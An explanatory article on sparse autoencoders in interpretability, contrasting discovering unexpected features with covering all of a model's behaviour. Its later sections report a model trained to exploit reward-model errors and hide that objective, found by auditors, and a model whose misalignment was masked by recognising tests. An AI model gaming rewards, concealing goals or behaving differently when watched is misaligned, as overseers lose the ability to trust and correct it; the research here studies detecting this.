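# Do sparse autoencoder features cover a language model's behaviour? Discovery versus completeness

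## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal states of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from inside a language model and produces an approximate copy, built as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many of these directions have a meaning that people can recognise. For example, one is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on text about neuroscience. SAEs have been a standard tool since about 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. Because the SAE learns its list of directions from data, it can reveal things that researchers were not looking for. Whether the list also accounts for what the model does is a harder question, and much of the answer depends on what the copy leaves out.

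### Activations and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activations that SAE researchers study most come from the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a running sum. It starts as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds its own output. Each layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector of each token separately. After layer $\ell$ the stream holds

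$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. The stream gets crowded. It has some hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times more neurons than dimensions have fed into it.

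Activations inside an MLP can sometimes be interpreted one neuron, or coordinate, at a time, but often they cannot. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would not change the model's behaviour.

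### Directions and superposition

SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how models store concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The superposition hypothesis is that a model has more of these directions than dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept makes others register faintly, an effect called interference.

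A two-dimensional example shows why some interference between concepts can be acceptable. Three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next, and each represents a concept. If only the first concept is present, the activation measures 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the other two. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes both false readings, so in this case two dimensions represent three concepts without error. Errors occur only when two concepts appear together, because each then measures 0.5 instead of 1. This seldom happens if the concepts are rare.

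In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks learn this solution through training. They made synthetic data from features of known importance and trained a small network to compress them into fewer dimensions, then reconstruct them through a ReLU. With five features that were nearly always active and only two dimensions, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were active less often, the networks began to store extra ones, using directions that were not all at right angles.

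It is less certain whether large language models do the same. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat both hypotheses as unproven and the linear one as an approximation that holds in some settings. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) point to concepts that lie on circles in the activation spaces of two open models, Mistral and Llama. An SAE uses only straight directions, so it would spread a circular concept over several entries.

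A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is active on only one input, the model's average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it is active on two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. This result, along with failed attempts to train models with monosemantic neurons, led them to decompose the activations of an already trained model instead.

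### Encoder, code, decoder, loss

The mathematical problem is older than language models. In the 1990s neuroscientists looked for a dictionary of small patterns such that a few of them, added together, would reproduce any patch of a natural image. An SAE does this for activations. In the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, it has two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$:

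$$z = \text{ReLU}\left( W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}} \right)$$

The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The code has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, and almost all of them are zero for any one token. Each entry $z_i$ sets how strongly one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in activation space, contributes to the sum. A learned feature is one such entry, together with its direction and the inputs on which it is active. The dictionary is the full set of directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations from an MLP with 512 neurons.

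Training lowers a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term of the training loss is the squared error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths in the code multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Without a sparsity requirement, the task would have no unique solution, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can build the same vector in infinitely many ways. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the code sparser. An SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would leave the copy unchanged and halve the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

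The L1 penalty also makes feature values too small. Suppose an activation extends a distance $a$ along a single feature direction of length 1, and the SAE gives that feature the value $z$. The loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the value is too small by $\lambda/2$. If $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the value becomes zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with the TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error alone. According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline. Another successor, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies JumpReLU to the Qwen3-Instruct models.

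None of these losses rewards features for being interpretable, and none measures how the activation affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues count leaving out the output as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check on its interpretation. But it is a weakness for coverage, because reconstructing a small component of the activation reduces the loss very little, even if that component has a large effect on the output. Training may well miss it.

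### The activation as a sum, with a remainder

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as an equation that includes the part the SAE misses:

$$x = \sum_i z_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant offset and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The equation holds exactly for any dictionary, good or useless, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever remains of the activation after subtracting the offset and the active features. Dictionaries can differ in how much of the activation is left in $\varepsilon$ and in whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

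Suppose an activation is (3, 1, 0.5) and the SAE copies it using two learned directions, one along the first axis with strength 3 and one along the second with strength 1. The copy is (3, 1, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 0.5). The squared length of the activation is 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25, of which the copy reproduces 10, or about 98 percent. Variance explained, the usual summary, is a similar share computed over many activations, with distances measured from their average. It weights each part of an activation by its size, regardless of how useful that part is to the model. The cause of the error can't be identified from the error alone. The dictionary may have no direction along the third axis, or it may have one that a TopK rule with $k = 2$ dropped as the weakest of three.

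In practice, the remainder is large enough to matter and has some structure. It accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model. In larger open models, Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the activation could predict about half of the remainder.

### How features get their labels

Training yields directions and strengths, but no descriptions of what they represent. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a paper on a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, gives a hypothetical example of the hoped-for result. Given "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might split the activation at "me" into a feature for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports. People or another model have to come up with those names.

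The basic way to interpret a feature is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what they share. Doing this by hand is slow for a dictionary with millions of features. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automated version, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the same procedure to SAE features. A language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For the first five features of one dictionary, the scores ranged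 from 0.57, for a feature described as the number 5 along with some weaker activity on names and nouns, to −0.11, for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which sounds sensible but failed to predict the feature's activity.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure cheap enough for large dictionaries, at about 200 dollars to label a million features. They recorded feature activity over 10 million tokens and showed the labelling model 40 extracts of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked. In one of their tests, a scoring model gets the label and a mix of extracts and must pick out those on which the feature is active. Labels written from the strongest examples alone tended to be too narrow, while labels written from examples spread evenly over all levels of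 strength could be too broad to be informative. Some features had no simple description in terms of input. One of these made the model produce words about reputation, and was easier to describe by that effect. In a dictionary of about 131,000 entries for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 15 percent of the features never became active in the sample, so there were no active extracts from which to label them. With longer extracts, like those used in training, the figure was 5 percent.

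A poor label can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation that covers every instance of "stop" still scores well. *SAGE* (2025) replaces passive reading with an agent that forms explanations and tests them by experiment, partly because many SAE features are still active on several unrelated patterns. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, see no consensus on how to label features automatically. A label is best treated as a hypothesis about a feature, with its own error rate in addition to the SAE's.

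### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

The early dictionaries came from small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) answered this question for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, each with an L1 penalty, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They used scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating training loss to computing power, to decide how long to train the largest SAE.

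| Dictionary size | Features never active in a sample of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 (about 1 million) | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 (about 4 million) | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 (about 34 million) | about 65% |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. For the largest dictionary, that is less than one entry in 100,000. It has only about 12 million working features once the inactive ones are excluded. Better training can reduce the inactive share. Gao and colleagues soon afterwards reported that only 7 percent of features were inactive in a TopK dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4.

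To check whether labels fit, Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages from 0 (unrelated to the label) to 3 (a clean match). They did this first for a handful of features chosen for their straightforward meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Those ratings therefore show that readable features exist, but are weak evidence about the typical feature.

The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Up to 35 percent could therefore remain in the error term, which no feature in the dictionary captures. Even the dictionary with 34 million entries had no identifiable feature for some London boroughs that the model could name.

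## Why finding unexpected features is weaker evidence than coverage

Researchers who browse a dictionary sometimes find a learned feature that nobody had thought to look for. One good example is enough to show that such a feature exists. Full coverage means that the learned features include everything that matters to the model's behaviour, so a single omission would refute it, however many unexpected features researchers had found.

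The two claims also concern different sets. Let $D$ be the dictionary, $K$ the concepts that researchers had specified beforehand, and $U$ the underlying features, meaning the variables that the model itself uses. A discovery means

$$\exists f \in D:\ f \text{ matches nothing in } K$$

while full coverage means

$$\forall u \in U \text{ that affects behaviour},\ \exists f \in D:\ f \text{ matches } u$$

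Researchers can check for discoveries by reading $D$. To check coverage the same way, they would have to read $U$, but nobody has a list of $U$. Researchers trained SAEs in large part to produce one.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" tends to blur the difference between discovery and coverage. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, divided safety failures into known and unknown problems in *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, and hoped that auditors would learn to catch the unanticipated ones. Auditors could catch some of these through discoveries, but they would need coverage to be sure that none remain. Peng and colleagues separate tasks in which the researcher supplies a concept from tasks in which the concept is the result, and argue that SAEs are powerful for the latter even if other methods do better when the concept is already known. Their claim doesn't require coverage,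 since it could be true of a dictionary with enormous gaps.

### Enumerative safety

Coverage matters to safety researchers because they would like to make claims such as "a model will never lie", an example from *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). Ordinary testing measures average performance on a sample of inputs, but that claim also applies to inputs unlike any in the sample. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might offer a way round this, since researchers could check every feature instead of every input, though he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

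The plan to list all of a model's features goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). If every neuron stood for one feature, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. Superposition rules this out, so the paper treated any method that recovers the full list as a solution to superposition. Researchers later called the plan enumerative safety. In *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues describe an inspector who lists all of a model's features and calls the model safe if every feature is safe and suits the task, but unsafe if any feature is harmful or behaves in a way nobody understands. Cunningham and colleagues describe a more demanding version, in which the complete list also explains the model's computations and so guarantees that the model will not deceive anyone.

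Even a complete list of features would need careful interpretation. The 2022 paper pointed out that a model of the world has to represent unpleasant things, so we should expect even a harmless model to have a feature for deception. It would be more useful to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the chains of computation that connect features. That requires knowing the connections as well as the features.

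By 2025 some of the main users of SAEs had given up on the stronger claim of coverage. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in March that they would give basic SAE research lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the decision in a public exchange with Sam Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*. People had originally hoped that SAEs would find unknown unknowns, represent them crisply and ideally decompose activations completely. "Finding unknown unknowns remains promising but is a weaker claim alone," Nanda wrote, adding that his team had tested the other hopes. Marks disagreed that the team's experiments, which used probes, tested those hopes. In December 2025 the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still described SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but called near-complete reverse-engineering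 of a model far out of reach.

### Two dictionaries with the same number of surprises

A count of discoveries is weak evidence of coverage. Suppose a model uses 1,000,000 features, and two dictionaries each hold some of them without errors. A reader inspects 1,000 random entries from each dictionary and finds 100 surprising features in each sample.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
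| Model features it holds | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Entries inspected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Surprises | 100 | 100 |
| Model features it lacks | 900,000 | 100,000 |

Both inspections find 100 unexpected features, although one dictionary covers 10 percent of the model and the other 90 percent. Reading all of B would not reveal its coverage either. The reader would expect to find 90,000 unexpected features, but the same number could come from a model with a hundred million features, of which B would cover a much smaller share.

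The number of surprising features also depends on the reader. Someone who had studied the model for longer might find only 20 of the same 1,000 entries surprising, but the dictionary would be just as complete. If anything, a high rate of surprise is a reason to expect more surprises among the missing features, because it shows that the researchers could have predicted few of the model's features.

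Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary before training, so the size doesn't show how much of the model the SAE covers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this setting is distinct from the unknown number of features in the model. An SAE can have a million entries even if the model uses only ten thousand features. The surplus entries may be inactive, or they may duplicate or subdivide others. Some researchers call the entries "latents" because they still have to show that the entries match the model's own features.

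Estimating how much a dictionary covers requires information from outside the sample of features that researchers inspected. They could check the dictionary against a list of concepts that the model demonstrably has, or estimate the total number of features from the overlap between separately trained dictionaries.

### How coverage can fail

The example treated every feature as either present or absent. Real dictionaries can also fall short in other ways, though absence is probably common. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah discusses a dictionary of 13 million features that included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained, or more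 than a billion. He compared the missing features to dark matter, and thought that those below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible to recover. He also thought their rarity made them less important. That is reasonable for an average over ordinary text, but a safety guarantee has to include behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

A dictionary can also combine features that the model represents separately. Lewis Smith, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colours and three for shapes. Suppose these are perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation for a red circle is then "red" plus "circle", each with strength 1, so the total strength under the L1 penalty is 2. A single entry pointing halfway between "red" and "circle" can reproduce the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}$,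 or about 1.41. An SAE with enough entries therefore gets a lower loss by using nine, one for each combination, than by using the model's six features. The nine entries reconstruct the activations perfectly and each has an obvious label, but none stands for "red" alone. Anyone studying the effects of red would have to work out that three separate entries contain it.

The opposite mistake is to merge features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The merged feature would look correct until an input contained one of the two without the other.

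Nested concepts create a different problem because a feature can be active in only some of the right cases. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another feature is also active. A greyhound feature would break this condition if the dog feature were active on every dog. The loss is lower if the dog feature is inactive whenever the greyhound feature is active, an effect that researchers call absorption. Someone who read only the passages on which the dog feature was active would see only dogs and have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

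Finding such gaps means starting from the concept. Anthropic did this in what it called a preliminary experiment, using concepts from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each for their relevance to a concept, and the researchers checked whether the matching feature was active anywhere in the relevant ones. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to provide enough data. For brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, the features from the original paper were mostly inactive even on highly relevant text. One passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue got the maximum score for neuroscience, but the brain science feature was not active anywhere in it. Other features filled some of the gaps, including one that was active close to the word "brain", but the researchers still could not account for all clear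 instances of a concept with a set of interpretable features.

Even a dictionary that contained the right features could have the wrong labels. In the same experiment, the feature that responded to the most brain science snippets seemed to be about the methods of studies on human subjects. If 1 percent of the labels were wrong in a dictionary with 12 million working features, 120,000 features would be mislabelled, and an inspector who relied on the labels could miss a dangerous one.

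Some structure, like the circular concepts in Mistral and Llama, takes more than one direction to represent. Olah considers a model in which "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. The days would then form a continuous curve, with infinitely many directions and no reason to treat any as basic. An SAE might learn seven features, one for each day, which would look like a complete set but omit the points between days.

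Finally, a typical SAE describes the state of a model at one layer. The steps that produced that state are in earlier layers, including their attention blocks. Lewis Smith points out that a feature for Arabic text does not explain how the model recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to the alphabet alone or to grammar as well, which could determine whether it also activates on Persian, which uses a version of the same alphabet.

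### Whether there is a complete list to find

The two-dictionary example assumed that the model has a definite number of features. Lewis Smith questions this assumption, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis. He accepts that models represent many concepts as directions. Under the strong hypothesis, the whole computation consists of such directions, and each has a meaning people can understand. Smith thinks the many individual examples researchers have found support only the weaker claim that many concepts are represented this way.

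One of his objections is that "a simple concept" has no clear definition, since "dog" might be one concept or a collection of breeds. He also points out that a program can use internal variables, such as a loop counter, that have an exact role but correspond to nothing in the input or output. He further argues that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't explicitly represent anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a long search scored it higher, and there may be no single place in the program that represents the reason. If language models partly work like this, a perfect list of features would still leave out some causes of their behaviour. The estimate of a billion missing features would also be doubtful, since a model might answer questions about a coffee shop without having a feature for it.

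Smith and colleagues likewise find it unclear whether a set of "true concepts" exists, and they are pessimistic about fixing every flaw that would keep SAEs from capturing such a set. Dorrell cautions that splitting, absorption and the omission of certain features can all follow from the training objective, so they may reveal nothing about the model. He also found that real SAEs met his conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them as the test data became more distant from it. A claim that a model will never do something must also hold for distant data.

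Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. He argues that progress is measurable even without a precise definition of success. One test he proposes is to replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations of its features, and see whether the model performs as well as before. He concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Still, coverage can be a meaningful idea even if Lewis Smith is right about true features, because researchers can use a test like Gao's to ask how much of a model's behaviour an explanation reproduces without first settling how many features the model has.

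### When partial knowledge is enough

Finding an unexpected feature and testing its label well shows that the model's activations contain a pattern that varies with something the researchers had not specified, but not that the model uses the pattern. Olah describes an image model in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and the next detects dog heads. A probe on the earlier layer would find a "dog head" direction because those parts together predict a dog head, even though the model has not yet computed one. Researchers have to intervene on a pattern to learn whether the model uses it.

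An important finding can be useful even if researchers don't understand the rest of the model. The DeepMind team cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had not obtained the direction from an SAE, and they did not need a list of the model's other features to show that the original result was misleading.

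Marks takes this view further in the comments on the DeepMind post. A researcher there had compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but leave odd gaps. Marks replied that he doubted exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more useful than a vague, approximate kind. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the approximate version should be useful already. He agreed that people who had hoped for enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed.

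Marks attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He saw more value in cases where the problem is known but no data separates the wanted mechanism from the unwanted one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, for example, he and his colleagues used features to stop a biography classifier from relying on gender, without labelled examples that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later proved to work well too, which he accepted as a sign that the task had been easier than expected. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often, because researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

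None of these uses requires a claim that something is absent. The difference becomes clear if the two dictionaries serve as a search for a hazard. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model has one particular dangerous feature, which is as likely as any other to be in the dictionary. An inspector reads every entry and would recognise the feature on sight. If it turns up, the hazard is certain, whichever dictionary it came from. If it does not, and the dictionary covers a share $c$ of the model's features, the chance that the hazard exists is

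$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.1\,(1-c) + 0.9}$$

An empty search of dictionary A, where $c$ is 0.1, lowers the chance that the model has the feature only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, while an empty search of dictionary B, where $c$ is 0.9, lowers it to 1.1 percent. An inspector who does not know $c$ cannot tell how reassuring an empty search is. The calculation also makes both searches look more reassuring than they are, because it assumes that labels are correct, that the feature is not split into several and that dangerous features are no rarer than others.

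A reader commenting on Gao's essay wrote that a perfect answer to even one question about a model requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and considered this unattainable. A weaker assurance may be possible for a narrow class of hazards, since $c$ then needs to be known only for features of that class. Researchers could estimate $c$ by planting such hazards in models and counting how many their search recovers.

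## What has been found without looking for it

SAEs have succeeded most clearly when researchers had a question but no list of possible answers. Some of these questions are about a language model's behaviour, while others are about a collection of texts, where the SAE is only a tool for reading them.

### Hypotheses from labelled texts

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used SAEs to find which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. They converted each text into an embedding, a single vector that summarises it, and trained a small SAE of about a thousand features on these vectors. They then fitted a regression that predicts the outcome from the SAE's features, adjusting a penalty until only a chosen number of features, usually 20, had any weight. Finally, GPT-4o compared texts on which a selected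 feature was strongly active with texts on which it was weakly active, and wrote a label for the feature. Each label is a hypothesis, and one was that headlines get fewer clicks if they ask the reader a question.

A feature may predict the outcome well even though its label does not, because the label describes the feature imperfectly. The researchers prove a limit on this loss. Let $Y$ be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, let $Z$ record whether the feature is active on a text, and let $\hat{Z}$ record whether the text fits the label. The predictive power of the label is the gap in average outcome between texts that fit it and texts that do not:

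$$S(\hat{Z}) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=0]\,\right|$$

With $S(Z)$ defined in the same way for the feature,

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the label on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. Suppose a feature is active on 5 percent of headlines and has a gap of 0.20, and its label also fits 5 percent of headlines, with precision and recall both 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the label must have a gap of at least about 0.095.

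The main test used texts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini recorded which labels fitted each text, and the researchers checked whether these annotations predicted the outcome. The SAE had no role at this stage. The researchers generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to randomly chosen readers, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. A hypothesis counted as significant only if it predicted the outcome after controlling for the other 19, at a threshold corrected for 20 tests.

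In a second test, the researchers knew the right answers. They marked a Wikipedia article as positive if it belonged to any of the 5 most common topics in the collection, and the method had to identify those topics from the positive and negative articles alone. They repeated this with 15 Wikipedia topics and with 5 topics of congressional bills. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect match.

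| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| NLParam (a small network whose neurons a language model labels) | 24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| BERTopic (clusters of similar texts) | 23 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC (a language model prompted with examples) | 20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

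The SAE method produced almost twice as many significant hypotheses as any rival. A run on the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with about 15 hours and $70 for NLParam. Some of the hypotheses were also new. Earlier researchers had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. In a larger run, 28 of the 33 significant hypotheses still predicted the speaker's party after the researchers took those phrases into account. Other hypotheses were less informative. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans held the majority at the time and ran much of the day's business.

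In the known-answer test with five Wikipedia topics, the SAE method recovered only two exactly, one of them episodes of *The Simpsons*. For roads in the northeastern United States it proposed New York State routes, which is too narrow, and for battles since 1800 it proposed historical battles in general, which is too broad. With 15 topics the match was worse. BERTopic, which had produced only about half as many significant hypotheses, came close to the SAE method here. A method can therefore propose mostly sound hypotheses and still recover only part of what there is to find. On the real datasets, we can measure only soundness, because nobody has a full list of the things that make people click.

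### A flaw in a dataset

The DeepMind team that gave basic SAE research a lower priority found a flaw in its own data during the same project. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect requests with harmful intent. They compared harmful examples from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca, looking for the SAE features whose average activity differed most. One of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to be active on question marks. When the researchers looked at the data, they saw that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. A classifier trained on these examples could have scored well by treating a question mark as a sign that a request was harmless, and would then have missed harmful questions. The team also found other accidental differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the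 main experiment.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind doubted that they would have noticed the problem from probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. But they cite another group that found similar flaws without an SAE, by running a probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Smith and colleagues guessed that this method would have worked for them too, so the SAE may have saved time without finding anything that simpler tools could not.

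The discovery was more about the data than the model. The team points out that an SAE trained on one model could expose such a flaw in data meant for another, larger model. Cleaning the data also made the ordinary probes more reliable, and they then outperformed the SAE features at detecting harmful intent.

### Concepts as outputs and as inputs

This mixture of good and bad results fits the distinction Peng and colleagues draw between supplying a concept and discovering one. Someone building a detector of harmful intent supplies the concept, while someone asking what makes people click on a headline is trying to discover it. The paper calls a concept "unknown" if researchers could not have named it in advance as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that headlines mentioning it get more clicks.

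A researcher who already knows which concept to look for has several good methods, such as training a probe on collected examples or asking a language model. An SAE is at a disadvantage for this task because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. The other methods are less help when nobody knows which concept to look for. An SAE can help in that case because it supplies a list of candidates short enough to search and specific enough to be useful.

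An unreliable feature also does more harm in detection than in the search for hypotheses. If a feature for surprise is inactive on half of all surprising headlines, a detector built on it misses half of them. A researcher looking for hypotheses needs the feature only to get the idea that surprise might matter. A person or a language model can then annotate every headline for surprise directly and test the hypothesis.

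The argument rests partly on the assumption that coverage is incomplete, because part of its explanation for the poor results on known concepts is that the SAE loses information. The final check can reject a bad hypothesis that came from a misleading feature, but it can't supply a good one that no feature suggested.

The evidence for the position is still fairly narrow. One of its two main examples, the work on headlines and speeches, is by the same five researchers. The other used close relatives of SAEs to trace how a model plans the rhymes in a poem. The paper also lists shorter examples, including a comparison of two versions of the model OLMo 2 that used features to find that the larger one was better at archaic spellings. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues similarly generated hypotheses about how the responses of different chatbots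 vary, such as how often they end with a polite offer of further help. Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers will care more about known concepts, and that SAEs are starting to do better on those as well.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. None of the earlier examples involved a model with a hidden objective.

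The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained the model on synthetic documents that described these errors as real findings by a group at Oxford, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggested it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Further training taught it to conceal this objective.

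| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then the same kind of feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Leading prompts, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

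A single researcher solved the game for Team 1. The game's instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviours, so the researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with such behaviours and looked at which features were active. One of these features was most active on the synthetic documents, and reading those documents revealed the answer. Team 2 took longer. Its members catalogued strange behaviours, listed them in a prompt, and found that the relevant feature was the eighth most active. Team 3 wrote the opening words of a private note for the model to continue, sampled hundreds of continuations, and noticed that some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study.

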